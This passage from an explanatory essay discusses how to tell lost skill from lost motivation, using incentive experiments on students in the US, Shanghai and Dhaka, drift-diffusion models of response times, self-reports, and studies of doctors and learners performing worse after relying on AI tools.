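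The study's entry in a trial registry (2018) gives average unpaid scores of 10.2 in the United States and 20.5 in the final Shanghai sample. On a rough conversion to log-odds, payment raised American performance by about 0.24 and Shanghai performance by about 0.07. If payment only widened the value gap and left β unchanged, the stakes test would imply that the American students were more skilled or that a dollar was worth more to them. Greater skill is hard to believe, because they scored about half as high without payment. Gneezy and colleagues argue instead that payment increased effort, and that the Shanghai students were already trying about as hard as they could.

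On that account, the paid score is the better measure of ability, and the difference between the paid and unpaid scores comes from effort students held back when they weren't paid. In the softmax model, by contrast, a large enough prize makes anyone almost perfect. The effort account probably suits school tests better, because a student who has never learned algebra can't solve an equation however large the prize. The weakest American students attempted more questions when they were paid, but their scores hardly improved.

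Effort is only one possible explanation. The Shanghai students had less room to improve, but this accounts for only part of the difference, since a rise of 0.24 in log-odds would still have given them about 0.8 more correct answers. They may also have cared less about the money. Even with its purchasing power matched, it may not have mattered equally to both groups, just as the same prize may not matter equally to the chess player in both months.

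Gneezy and colleagues estimate that the same gain on the real PISA test would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in mathematics in 2012. But payment closed only about a seventh of the gap between their two samples, which were not nationally representative. The rest of the gap could reflect differences in ability, or in effort that $25 was not enough to motivate.

Hossain's *Is the learning crisis partly a motivation crisis?* describes a similar experiment with 1,562 students in grades 6 to 8 in Dhaka, Bangladesh. A cash reward of about 50 US cents raised scores by about 0.45 standard deviations, while certificates and public recognition raised them by about 0.18. Girls gained more than boys, particularly when their parents would hear about it. In the American sample boys had gained more, so a prize can be worth different amounts to different people.

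Two features of the Dhaka experiment would not suit a stakes test. Students kept the reward only if they scored at least 80%, so an extra correct answer was worth a lot to a student near that score and nothing to one far below it. The students then took an identical test without rewards, and those who had been offered rewards earlier still did better than the control group. Hossain attributes this to lingering motivation and warns against interpreting it as learning. If a prize similarly improved the chess player's next few unpaid games, her unpaid log-odds would be too high and the slope too small, and the observer would underestimate her skill. Measuring unpaid play before announcing any prize avoids this.

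Some of the older evidence is no longer usable. Part of a 2011 paper on motivation and intelligence tests combined the results of earlier studies, including a 1978 paper by a psychologist whom a government investigation had found guilty of fabricating results. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) reports that the 2011 paper's authors withdrew it. The American and Bangladeshi experiments collected their own data, so their results don't depend on the 2011 paper.

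### What response times add

The observer can also time her decisions. Psychologists often analyze response times with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until one option has enough support. The running total starts at zero. It drifts toward the better option at an average rate v, the *drift rate*, while noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches a, and the worse one if it reaches −a. A larger a means more caution, because she waits for stronger evidence. If we choose units in which the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model gives

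log-odds = 2·a·v

average decision time = (a/v)·tanh(a·v)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. An observer who knows only the accuracy can work out the product of a and v, but not their separate values. The decision time gives a second equation, so the observer can solve for both.

Suppose the chess player took an average of 10 seconds per decision in January, not counting the time needed to take in the position and move the piece. Her log-odds of 2.0 then imply a caution of 3.6 and a drift rate of 0.28. By October her log-odds have halved, so the product of the two has halved. If she has become half as cautious, she will now take about 3.0 seconds. If her drift rate has halved, she will take about 12.1. (Psychologists developed the model for choices that take a second or two, so for chess this is only an illustration.)

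The observer can therefore tell a slow, inaccurate player from a hasty one without paying anybody. But the drift rate still depends on both skill and value. Models of preference choices usually assume that v = d·g, where g is the value gap and d measures how efficiently the person turns that gap into evidence. The log-odds become 2·a·d·g, so β equals 2·a·d. Response times separate a from the product d·g, but they don't separate d from g. An average of 12.1 seconds fits both a player who has become half as good at comparing moves and one who cares half as much about the difference.

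Caution is also ambiguous. A player who cares less about winning has less reason to think for a long time, so she may play quickly because she has lost interest. The laboratory study of IQ tests similarly distinguishes how much extra time improves a person's answers from how much time the person wants to spend. But as Gneezy and colleagues point out, a student may also guess quickly because she can't answer the question, in which case low ability causes the low effort.

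Response times are more useful when combined with a prize. The drift rate is then d·(g + λk), and the observer can run the stakes test on it instead of on the log-odds. The careless player's β rose from 0.5 to 0.67 when the observer offered $1. If she only thought for longer, her caution rose and d stayed the same. The ratio of her drift rates with and without the prize is then 3 to 2, which correctly implies a value gap of $2. If she concentrated harder and d rose instead, the ratio is 2 to 1, and the observer again wrongly concludes that the gap has shrunk to $1.

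### Asking the person

The simplest extra measurement is to ask the player how much she cares about winning. Using her answer requires a normative assumption about how she reports her interest, but the assumption can be weaker than complete honesty. Let y_t be the logarithm of the strength of interest she reports, and suppose that

y_t = s_t + h + e_t

where s_t is her true log reward strength, h is a fixed habit of exaggerating or understating, and e_t is a random error. Subtracting January's report from October's removes h. Someone who always claims to care twice as much as she does would still report the change correctly, on average.

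Even an imprecise report helps. If log skill and log reward strength both follow random walks with a monthly variance of 0.01, the estimate of her October skill from the games alone is 0.71 of its January level, as calculated earlier. If she then says that winning matters half as much to her as it did, and the reported change has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.79. If her report were exact, the estimate would rise to 1.00, and lost interest would explain the whole decline.

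The calculation fails if the way she reports her goals changes along with her skill. A player who has started losing may protect her pride by saying she never cared much about winning. She would then report caring less because her skill had fallen, and the observer would attribute the decline to her goals. Gneezy and colleagues raise the same problem with surveys that ask students how hard they tried, since a student may have stopped trying because she could not answer the test questions.

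The equal fatigue ratings after a day of hard or easy mental work suggest that people can also misjudge their own condition. Reports about events are easier to trust than reports about how much someone cares, because an observer can check only the events against a record. In a 2026 study by Liu, Christian and colleagues, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 37 participants said they had not used the assistant, and the chat logs showed that 84% of them had sent it no messages.

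### Performance after relying on AI

Researchers have begun to measure whether people who get used to AI tools perform worse without them. If so, these people may have lost ability or may be trying less hard, and a remedy for one might not help with the other.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least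 one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The doctors may have become worse at recognizing adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully because they were used to having help. The study cannot separate these explanations, because nobody varied the stakes and the quality measures did not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the intestine. Budzyń and colleagues describe a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour", a word that covers both possibilities.

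AI may not be the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study, and notes that the season, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. Busier doctors may have had less time for each patient, which would reduce their effort without reducing their ability.

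*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The trial found no lasting decline in the share of examinations in which the doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

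| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after giving up the software differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once people stop using the software.

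A drop that disappeared quickly would suggest reduced vigilance more than lost ability, much as recovery after a rest suggests fatigue. But no doctor in either study went through both decline and recovery. The studies also used different software and counted different growths. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI compared with before had a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. The ranges overlap, and both are compatible with a modest decline.

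The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning. By the last phase they were on average almost two years into the study, and ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by the software. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The Norwegian registry did record inspection time, the closest measure here to a response time, but Pedersen and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it was comparable only for examinations in which the doctor removed no tissue.

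Liu and colleagues used randomized experiments, which avoid many of these problems. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12, after which the researchers removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the assistant group solved 57%, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. The groups may have differed in ability, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion.

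The second experiment tested everyone before the assistant appeared and found a smaller difference. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. They skipped 10% and 7% respectively, a difference that was not significant. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers did worst, solving 65% and skipping 13%. But they had chosen to use it that way, so the assistant may not be the reason they did worse.

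Skipping a problem can reflect low ability as well as low motivation, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a measure of motivation "independent of ability" because wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score. Suppose a participant works on a problem only if p·g is greater than c, where p is her chance of solving it, g is what solving it is worth to her, and c is the effort required. Lower ability reduces p and lower interest reduces g, so either could make her skip. The lack of a penalty removes the risk of guessing, but working out a fraction still takes effort.

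Skipping doesn't account for the whole difference either. In the first experiment, the AI group solved about 71% of the problems it attempted, and the control group about 83%. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the control group and solved the extra problems at its usual rate, its overall score would have risen from 57% to about 63%. The remaining 11-point gap could reflect less effort on attempted problems or less ability. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in 15 minutes, but the AI group may have missed a chance to improve, since the control group had just practiced on 12 problems without help.

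The researchers could easily add a stakes test to this design by offering a random half of each group a small payment for every correct answer on the last three problems. If payment closed the gap, reduced effort would be the likely cause. If the gap remained even with larger payments, missed practice or lost ability would be more likely. Because the assistant is assigned at random, money should matter about equally to both groups at the start, which the comparison between American and Shanghai students could not ensure. The researchers would still have to assume that using the assistant had not changed how much the money mattered to participants.
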